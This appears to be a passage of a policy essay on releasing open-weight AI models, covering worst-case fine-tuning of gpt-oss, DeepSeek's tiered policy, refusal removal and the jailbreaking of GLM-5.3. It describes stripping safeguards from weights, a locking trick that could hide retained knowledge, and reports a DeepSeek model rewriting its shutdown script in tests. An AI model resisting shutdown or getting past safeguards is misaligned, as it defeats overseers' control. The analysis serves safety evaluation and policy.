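The safety gap is measured by multiplying a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge by the share of harmful requests it answers, then calculating how much that product rises when the model's refusals are removed. In the Llama 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, answered about 55% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85%. Removing the refusals hardly changed those scores. But most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and the models without refusals answered up to 95%. If the rate rose from 5% to 95% at both sizes, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues also found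 that the gap grew with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

This finding partly results from how the gap is measured. If refusal training keeps the first figure near zero, the gap roughly reflects the stripped model's knowledge, which increases with model size. The scores also include correct guesses. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the largest Llama's score is twice that of the smallest.

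Developers still have good reason to test more than the version they plan to publish. With refusals intact, effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant as the models grew, because the larger ones knew more but were also better at refusing. A developer that tested only the release version would have seen no increase in danger.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A real attacker might also teach the model new skills. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch.

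Further training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without making it worse at difficult science questions. For biology, Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist material. They compared the result with a version of o3, OpenAI's hosted reasoning model, that did not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

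| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical details that papers often leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers | Knowledge of the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
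| TroubleshootingBench | Solving problems in protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The last test, debugging protocols, is the most informative because a model can't find the answers on the web. Experts with doctorates wrote out protocols they had used themselves, introduced a mistake and described what happened. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the expert benchmark on long answers but below it on debugging protocols. On four other tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

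The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. The results contributed to its decision to publish.

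For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder puzzles and five simulated computer networks. The training made little difference. Every version scored at or below o3, and no model broke into any of the networks without hints. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not against a monitored live system.

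The cybersecurity result is now mostly of historical interest. The model failed largely because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and stopped too early, and these weaknesses tend to shrink as models generally improve. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. An open model with comparable skills would need a new test before release.

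Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have fallen short of the worst case. Their specialist dataset was fairly small, their software for running the model was simple, and they did not train the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. However, they fine-tuned only their own model this way. The other open models would probably have scored higher with the same fine-tuning, and gpt-oss would then have seemed to add less to what open models could already do.

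### What filtering did for gpt-oss

OpenAI used filters built for GPT-4o to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from gpt-oss's pretraining data. It also cut several collections of biology text roughly in half. To test the effect of that cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the cut. After they removed refusals from both models, the two performed about equally well on biology.

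This result is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks, because halving the text on a subject is a much milder step than removing it. O'Brien and colleagues lowered biology scores by leaving out nearly all the hazardous documents they could identify, whereas a model trained on half of a subject's textbooks still learns most of what the full set contains. The comparison also doesn't show what effect the weapons filters had. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering produced no "easy wins", and suggest that an attacker might not gain much either by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

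### The case for judging marginal risk

OpenAI's decision rested partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. On this argument, if anyone can already download a model that is equally good at virology, withholding another one keeps a useful tool from hospitals but doesn't make an attacker less capable. A developer that ignored marginal risk could hold back a harmless model indefinitely because it answers questions that a library can also answer.

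The main weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose experts could rate dangerous capability from 0 to 100, the best open model was at 40, and 60 was the point of serious danger. If developers accept any release that adds no more than 5 points to the best open model, then after *n* releases the best one can be at

$$c_n = 40 + 5n$$

It reaches 60 after four releases, even though each developer can truthfully say that its model added little. Lowering the allowance to 2 points only delays this until the tenth release. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning in their paper and say developers should consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

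One solution is to keep the comparison but add a fixed limit. In the example, the fourth release would fail because it reaches 60, however little it adds. Two proposals take this approach. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several tiers of openness, with each decision based on demonstrated safety instead of precedent. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for stricter conditions as models become more capable, and suggests that developers may one day give some weights only to verified recipients.

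A fixed limit is hard to apply because someone has to decide what level of capability is too dangerous. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the experts on one biology test and below them on others, and nobody can convert those scores directly into a probability of harm. Even so, an uncertain limit seems better than none. If developers only compare each new model with those already available, they can justify releasing a model of any capability, as long as each step up is small enough.

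A hosted model is a poor baseline for what attackers can freely get, because its developer can filter requests and close accounts. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals to represent what someone might extract by jailbreaking it. This is a reasonable upper bound, but the same capability would be easier to misuse in downloadable weights.

### Inkling and the idea of opening in stages

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to IBM, Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and its license lets anyone run and fine-tune it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is selling Inkling as a model customers can adapt. The company never presented it as the strongest model available.

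*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains Thinking Machines' release decision. The company ran three kinds of test on Inkling and a smaller version. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tried harmful requests in text, images and audio, across 17 languages, and paired each with a harmless request that looked similar.

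Four outside organizations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The third kind of test was a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities, like the one OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

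Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. On its own, this marginal-risk argument would be open to the objection about rising baselines. But the company says that not advancing dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. This question is particularly relevant because the company also sells a fine-tuning service.

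For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes a staged release. The developer might begin with a monitored API, then offer fine-tuning on its own servers or give access to vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. Defenders could use the earlier stages to repair software before attackers have the same tool, so a model that is too risky to publish today could become safe enough later.

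The plan depends on defenders acting quickly. If a rival publishes a similar model three months later, the staged release has given defenders three months. Staging also suits cybersecurity better than virology, because a company can patch a software flaw in days, while a country may need years to build defenses against a new virus. Removing the laboratory knowledge from the virology model may therefore make more sense than waiting.

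Thinking Machines also wants to know whether curating the pretraining data or intervening after pretraining can reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialized knowledge, while leaving general intelligence intact. It calls this an open research question and did not base Inkling's release on it.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models are among the most widely used, appeared to have done no safety testing before it released V3.2 in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade.

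On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new policy. The document was gone from its website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). That article described the contents from copies that readers had saved. The reason for the removal is unclear. 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it no longer treats approval to offer a model on its own servers as approval to publish the weights. It assigns each model one of three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model with modest overall scores can therefore be in the top tier for biology.

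| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, protective measures, a test without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
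| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

The red lines describe outcomes that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. They draw on a framework by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of that framework to assess leading models. According to 观察者网, each line reflects where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

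DeepSeek also tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The red lines set a fixed limit, which a purely marginal test lacks. 程 reports that DeepSeek also records, for each danger, what the model adds and how it contributes to the cumulative risk. This directly addresses the problem of rising baselines, at least for models that reach the second tier.

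The tiers are relative, though, which leaves two gaps. If another company publishes a more dangerous virology model, DeepSeek's next model can fall into L1 and avoid the red-line analysis without being any safer. A model can also drop from L3 to L2 if hosted models improve while it waits for approval, and DeepSeek would then no longer need to document a safety margin. A better design would apply the red lines to every model above a fixed level of capability.

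Outsiders will also find it hard to check the decisions. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts but does not have to.

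### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category by default if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, a model with 41 billion active parameters, like Inkling, would cross the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens:

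$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (41 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{25}$$

The EU AI Act exempts providers of most free and open-source models from duties such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Providers of those models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Such protection can do little for the weights once they are public.

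The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of such a model. It also doesn't explicitly require a worst-case fine-tuning test, but a test that leaves out fine-tuning, the easiest attack on an open model, is arguably not adversarial.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which is more detailed than the law. Those that sign it commit to a written safety framework, and to safeguards that take into account how they release the model and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The code also lists four risks for them to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's four areas are nearly identical, which may make it easier for the company to sell its models in Europe.

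### American and Chinese rules

US federal policy has mostly favored open weights. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release more open-weight models.

A binding California law, passed in September 2025, requires large developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. These duties apply whether the model is open or hosted. Like the EU's rules, they mostly require developers to test and disclose, and they let the developer decide whether to publish the weights.

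China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and set no separate procedure for publishing weights. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have also signed voluntary safety commitments amid growing concern about risk in the country (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue.

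The Chinese government can stop a release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they let the companies publish them. That may be right, but officials could also have allowed the releases without examining the models closely.

### Whether any rule rewards removing knowledge

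None of these laws requires a developer to filter dangerous biology out of its training data or to delete a module. The EU's code of practice comes closest to recognizing specific techniques. Its examples of possible safeguards include filtering the training data, screening inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and delaying the publication of weights. It doesn't rank them, even though anyone who downloads the weights can leave off an output filter. Removable modules are not among the examples and would have to qualify as an emerging method.

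China has had a standard that prescribes filtering of training data since 2024. Under it, providers of generative AI services should not collect training text from any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The standard mainly covers political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a filter that met it could leave virology papers in the training data.

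Under its risk management policy, DeepSeek prefers safeguards for L2 models that still work after release, and it cleans and filters their pretraining data. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

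DeepSeek grades each risk area separately, so a developer could earn a lower tier by removing dangerous knowledge, even though the tiers don't name a method. A model that would be L3 for biology might drop to L1 if its developer had filtered enough virology out of the training data or deleted it from the weights, and it could keep its full strength in medicine or programming. But if the test only switched off the outside filters, methods that merely suppress the knowledge would earn the lower tier too. A model treated with RMU can score low on virology until someone fine-tunes it, so it could earn the same tier as a model that never learned the subject. To tell the two apart, DeepSeek would have to fine-tune the weights as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

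## What happens to open weights after release

The image generator Stable Diffusion is an early example of how users respond to filters and filtered training data. Stability AI and its partners published the weights in August 2022, along with a filter that checked each finished picture for sexual content and blanked out the ones it flagged. The filter ran as a separate program on the user's computer, so users could switch it off.

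For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI filtered the training data instead. A classifier estimated how likely each picture was to be sexual, and the company kept only those that scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users complained that the new model drew people badly and no longer imitated many well-known artists. The model probably lost the artists' styles because the company had also replaced the part that reads the user's description. Stability AI accepted the complaint about people, saying that the filter had sharply reduced their number in the training data. Within two weeks it released version 2.1, trained further with the threshold raised to 0.98.

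A cautious classifier may remove photographs of swimmers from the training data, leaving the model with fewer examples of shoulders. Filtering virology out of text should bother fewer users, because far fewer people want advanced virology than pictures of people.

Users could also keep using version 1.5, which had no such gap, and many did. In 2024 its publisher, Runway, deleted it from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, but other people had already uploaded copies.

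### Thousands of models that no longer refuse

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 language models whose weights someone had edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2026). Stokel-Walker, writing for Transformer in November, counted over 6,500 models with safeguards removed as of July.

A Financial Times journalist removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the law firm Akerman. The newspaper's modified models then responded to requests about biological weapons and malware that the originals refuse. The creator of the tool the journalist used says people have made more than 3,500 modified models with it, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

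These figures are good evidence that refusal training doesn't last in an open-weight model, but poor evidence about harm. One person may download a model ten times, or download it and never run it, while a single download can serve thousands of people. Gizmodo reports, for example, that a start-up called Abliteration sells access to a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, without many of its safeguards. People also want such models for ordinary reasons, such as writing crime fiction or testing their own company's security. Download counts don't show what share of downloads go to people planning serious harm. If it were one in 100,000, 13 million downloads would include 130 of them, and if it were one in 10 million, there would be one or two.

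Harm from open models is also hard to observe. Anthropic can describe misuse of Claude because it keeps records of what people ask, while the developer of a downloaded model has no such records. Published cases would therefore mostly involve hosted models even if open ones did more damage. Some misuse of open models is still reported. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article about tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute, mentions reports of attackers who installed an open-weight model in a cloud system they had taken over.

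The counts also cover only the removal of refusals. If someone removes the refusals from a model trained without virology data, the model will try to answer virology questions but will still lack the knowledge to do so. There seems to be no similar count of people trying to train such a model on the missing subject.

### What it cost to unlock GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on August 14, 2026. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation.

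*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on September 29, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to approved organizations in April. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a major reason for that restriction: Mythos Preview could turn separate software flaws into a complete attack.

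The main comparison used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and checks whether the model can write code that exploits it. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to a blog post by Vonk (2026), *Open weights, no brakes*. That difference is well within chance, because two equally good models would differ by at least six successes about half the time even if every attempt were independent, and repeated attempts at the same flaw aren't independent. On a second test, with 100 tasks in open-source software, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. The previous GLM model and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

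An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

As released, GLM-5.3 refuses openly harmful requests, but Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. According to Vonk, the team used about 2,200 hours of chip time, costing roughly $4,400, to remove the refusals from the weights. The model had refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterward it refused between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a practiced team could do the job for about $1,200. To run the model, an attacker would still need data-center hardware, which they could rent.

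Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this subject, because it doesn't publish its own weights and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk also notes that Anthropic's analysis leaves out Z.ai's two-week delay. Anthropic says the same simple techniques failed against its own guarded models, but that is a modest achievement, since AISI, the British government's institute, has found ways past the safeguards of every company it tested. I have seen no independent measurement of the $4,400 figure, but it is at least plausible, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release.

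### Other measurements of the same model

Four other organizations, including its developer, Z.ai, have published results for GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's figures. Vonk reports results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers tests by the security research firm Irregular.

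| Tester | What the figure measures | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, attempts that produced a complete exploit | 12% | Mythos Preview, 14% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, with credit for partial progress | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, partial credit, one attempt per task | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 32.6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best US score, 100% |
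| Irregular | Simulated attacks with several stages, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a different set |

Anthropic found a near tie and CAISI found a wide gap because they used different comparison models and different scoring. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models available by September and put it about four months behind. According to both, an open model in August could do roughly what the best closed model could do in the spring.

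The ExploitBench results don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into a real browser. The benchmark runs V8 without the protections that surround it in Chrome, and the flaws are already public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Irregular examined memorization in a separate test, where models had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Anthropic's one-day browser trial is better evidence that the model can find new flaws, but it is a single trial.

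### How far open models lag, and what restraint can buy

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, using 70 short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

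Other estimates are similar. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag in general ability or hacking may be a poor guide to the lag in virology, which none of these comparisons measured separately.

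A short lag limits what one cautious developer can achieve. Suppose five companies could each publish a model with some dangerous skill, and each has a 20% chance of doing so in any given month. The chance that a month passes without a release is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, and the average wait for the first release is 1.5 months. If one of the five promises never to publish, the chance of a month without a release rises to 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, and the average wait rises to 1.7 months, which is about six days longer.

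A developer that is well ahead of the others can give defenders much more time by restricting its model than one with close competitors can. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders a little over four months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted organizations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, so the head start was useful. But Anthropic could not extend it. The strongest open model for hacking changed twice that summer, first from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3, which CAISI found to be more capable than GLM-5.2, and then to GLM-5.3.

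The same limit applies to removing knowledge. If one developer deletes virology from its open model, attackers will use an equally capable model that still has it, if one is available to download. Deletion would protect the public much better if every company whose open models are among the most capable did it. There are few such companies, which makes this more plausible, but a single holdout would undo most of the benefit.

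### What users gain from open weights

Lower price is the easiest benefit to measure. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at their developers' advertised prices. For Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. Lower token use doesn't explain the open models' lower costs. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first stage of an exploit, but it cost $3.70 on average, compared with $7.26 for Opus.

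In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, to estimate the savings for the whole market. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet handled about 80% of the tokens. They estimated that customers would save $24.8 billion across 2025 if they switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. I would treat this as closer to an upper limit, because switching takes work and benchmarks miss some of what customers pay for, such as reliability and support. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from others, since they have already chosen a service that makes switching easy.

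The hospital in the virology example wants to keep its patient records in-house, which probably matters more to it than saving money. An open model can also run without an internet connection, and it stays the same until the hospital changes it. AISI lists privacy and this kind of dependability among the benefits of open weights. The hospital also can't lose access overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June.

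Much of the research on safeguards would have been impossible without open weights, and researchers would have had to rely on developers' claims. Deeb and Roger retrained Llama 3 to show that unlearning leaves facts in a model. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 downloadable models to compare their resistance to tampering.

Open models are also useful for defending software. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a scanning service that Z.ai launched with the model, and suggests that companies could use GLM-5.3 to look for hidden bugs more cheaply. In the security firm Semgrep's own benchmark (2026), GLM-5.3 detected flaws about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost much less.

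Defenders don't need open weights to find flaws, since Anthropic's partners found more with a hosted model. But only organizations that Anthropic had approved could take part in that program. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software can run GLM-5.3 without applying to anyone, and a company with secret source code can scan that code without sending it elsewhere. Abliteration also argues that defenders need its unguarded models to reproduce what attackers do, because ordinary models refuse to help. SC Media reports this argument along with critics' worries about misuse. Nobody has measured whether GLM-5.3 has helped defenders or attackers more.

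Open weights also spread control over AI, though only partly. Once a company publishes a model, neither it nor its government can decide who may use it. But only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and they can stop publishing at any time, as DeepSeek's new policy would allow. A hospital that depends on open weights can keep using its current model but has no guarantee of getting the next one.

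### Who loses if a developer deletes a subject first

Open weights would keep most of these benefits if the developer deleted advanced virology before publishing them. The model would cost the same to run and be just as private. Few users would notice the deletion unless it also damaged the model's knowledge of related medicine and ordinary biology. Whether it does depends heavily on the method. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* left general scores almost unchanged, while REX lowered Qwen3.5's scores on biology and health by about 20 points.

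The vetted laboratory loses the most. If it can get approved access to a hosted version, it mainly loses privacy and pays more. A vaccine group in a country that the developer or its government doesn't trust may get no access. It could fine-tune the open model on virology papers, as an attacker would have to, and would presumably have better papers and more expertise than the attacker. But a small group without machine-learning engineers might not manage it. Researchers who study dangerous capabilities would also lose something, because they need models that have those capabilities.

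Deleting hacking skills would harm legitimate uses much more. Finding a flaw takes largely the same work whether the person plans to fix it or exploit it, so deletion would remove most of the defensive benefit described above. It could also make the model worse at programming.

It isn't clear what a developer would have to leave out of training to keep a model from gaining cyber skills. Z.ai said that the cyber skills of GLM-5.3 "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded the training after pretraining. Axios reports that the company deliberately had the model practice cyber tasks. If practice produced most of the skill, a developer could skip it and lose little else. If the skill came mainly from getting better at programming and reasoning, filtering out texts about hacking wouldn't remove it. Irregular's results suggest that familiarity with open-source code also helps, and nobody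 building a programming model will filter that out. Virology is a better candidate for deletion because more of it consists of specific facts that appear in few documents.

### Whether outsiders can check that a capability is gone

Japan's AI Safety Institute at first badly underestimated GLM-5.3. In its first run on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, while the older GLM-5.2 scored 2.80. The testers found in the records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings that control the model's reasoning and how much of that reasoning it gets back as it works, its score rose to 8.34, the highest of the three models compared.

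The testers had good reason to be suspicious because the newer model had done worse than its predecessor, although other people had reported that the newer one was good at hacking. But someone checking whether a developer has removed a model's knowledge of virology expects a low score, so they may not look for a mistake in the test when they get one. The institute also warns that people who run an open-weight model can change its tools, the information it is given and the number of attempts it gets, so the model may have capabilities that testers did not observe.

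Outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a hosted one because they can fine-tune it. They could adapt Deeb and Roger's method by retraining the model on some virology facts and asking it about others that can't be inferred from them. If it answered those better than chance, and had no other way to know them, the knowledge was still in the weights. Failing to recover anything is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since another attacker might do better. For example, the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* resisted its makers' fine-tuning, but Rosati and colleagues quickly overcame that resistance with different settings.

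A fairer test would measure whether the model relearns virology faster than a model that never saw the subject learns it. The tester needs a second model of the same size, with the same training apart from the virology. O'Brien and colleagues could make such comparisons because they had trained both models themselves. An outside tester can't afford to train a second version of a leading model. The developer could train a pair of small models using the same filter and publish both. Outsiders could then test the filter, but not the large model itself.

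All of this assumes that the developer is honest. A dishonest one could use a lock like the one El Feghali and colleagues designed, so that to anyone without the key, the model would seem never to have learned the subject. Scanning the weights reveals part of their lock, but a better one might leave fewer signs, as the proof about undetectable triggers suggests. To rule out deception, inspectors would have to examine the training data and the training run as well as the finished model. The developer could not safely publish the text it had removed from the training data, because attackers could learn from it, so a government institute would probably have to inspect it in confidence.

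The check would also have to happen before the weights are released. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai was due to release the weights, and Japan's institute took about two months. Defenders can use those reports to decide which software to fix first, but the reports came too late to stop the release. Thinking Machines let four outside organizations test Inkling before release, which is a better way to check a deletion, provided the testers are allowed to fine-tune the weights.

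Even a sound inspection applies only to the file the inspectors saw. Somebody can teach the subject back to the model and upload the result under a similar name, as thousands of people have done after removing a model's refusals. The hospital can guard against this if the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the inspected file, because any change to the weights would change the fingerprint.
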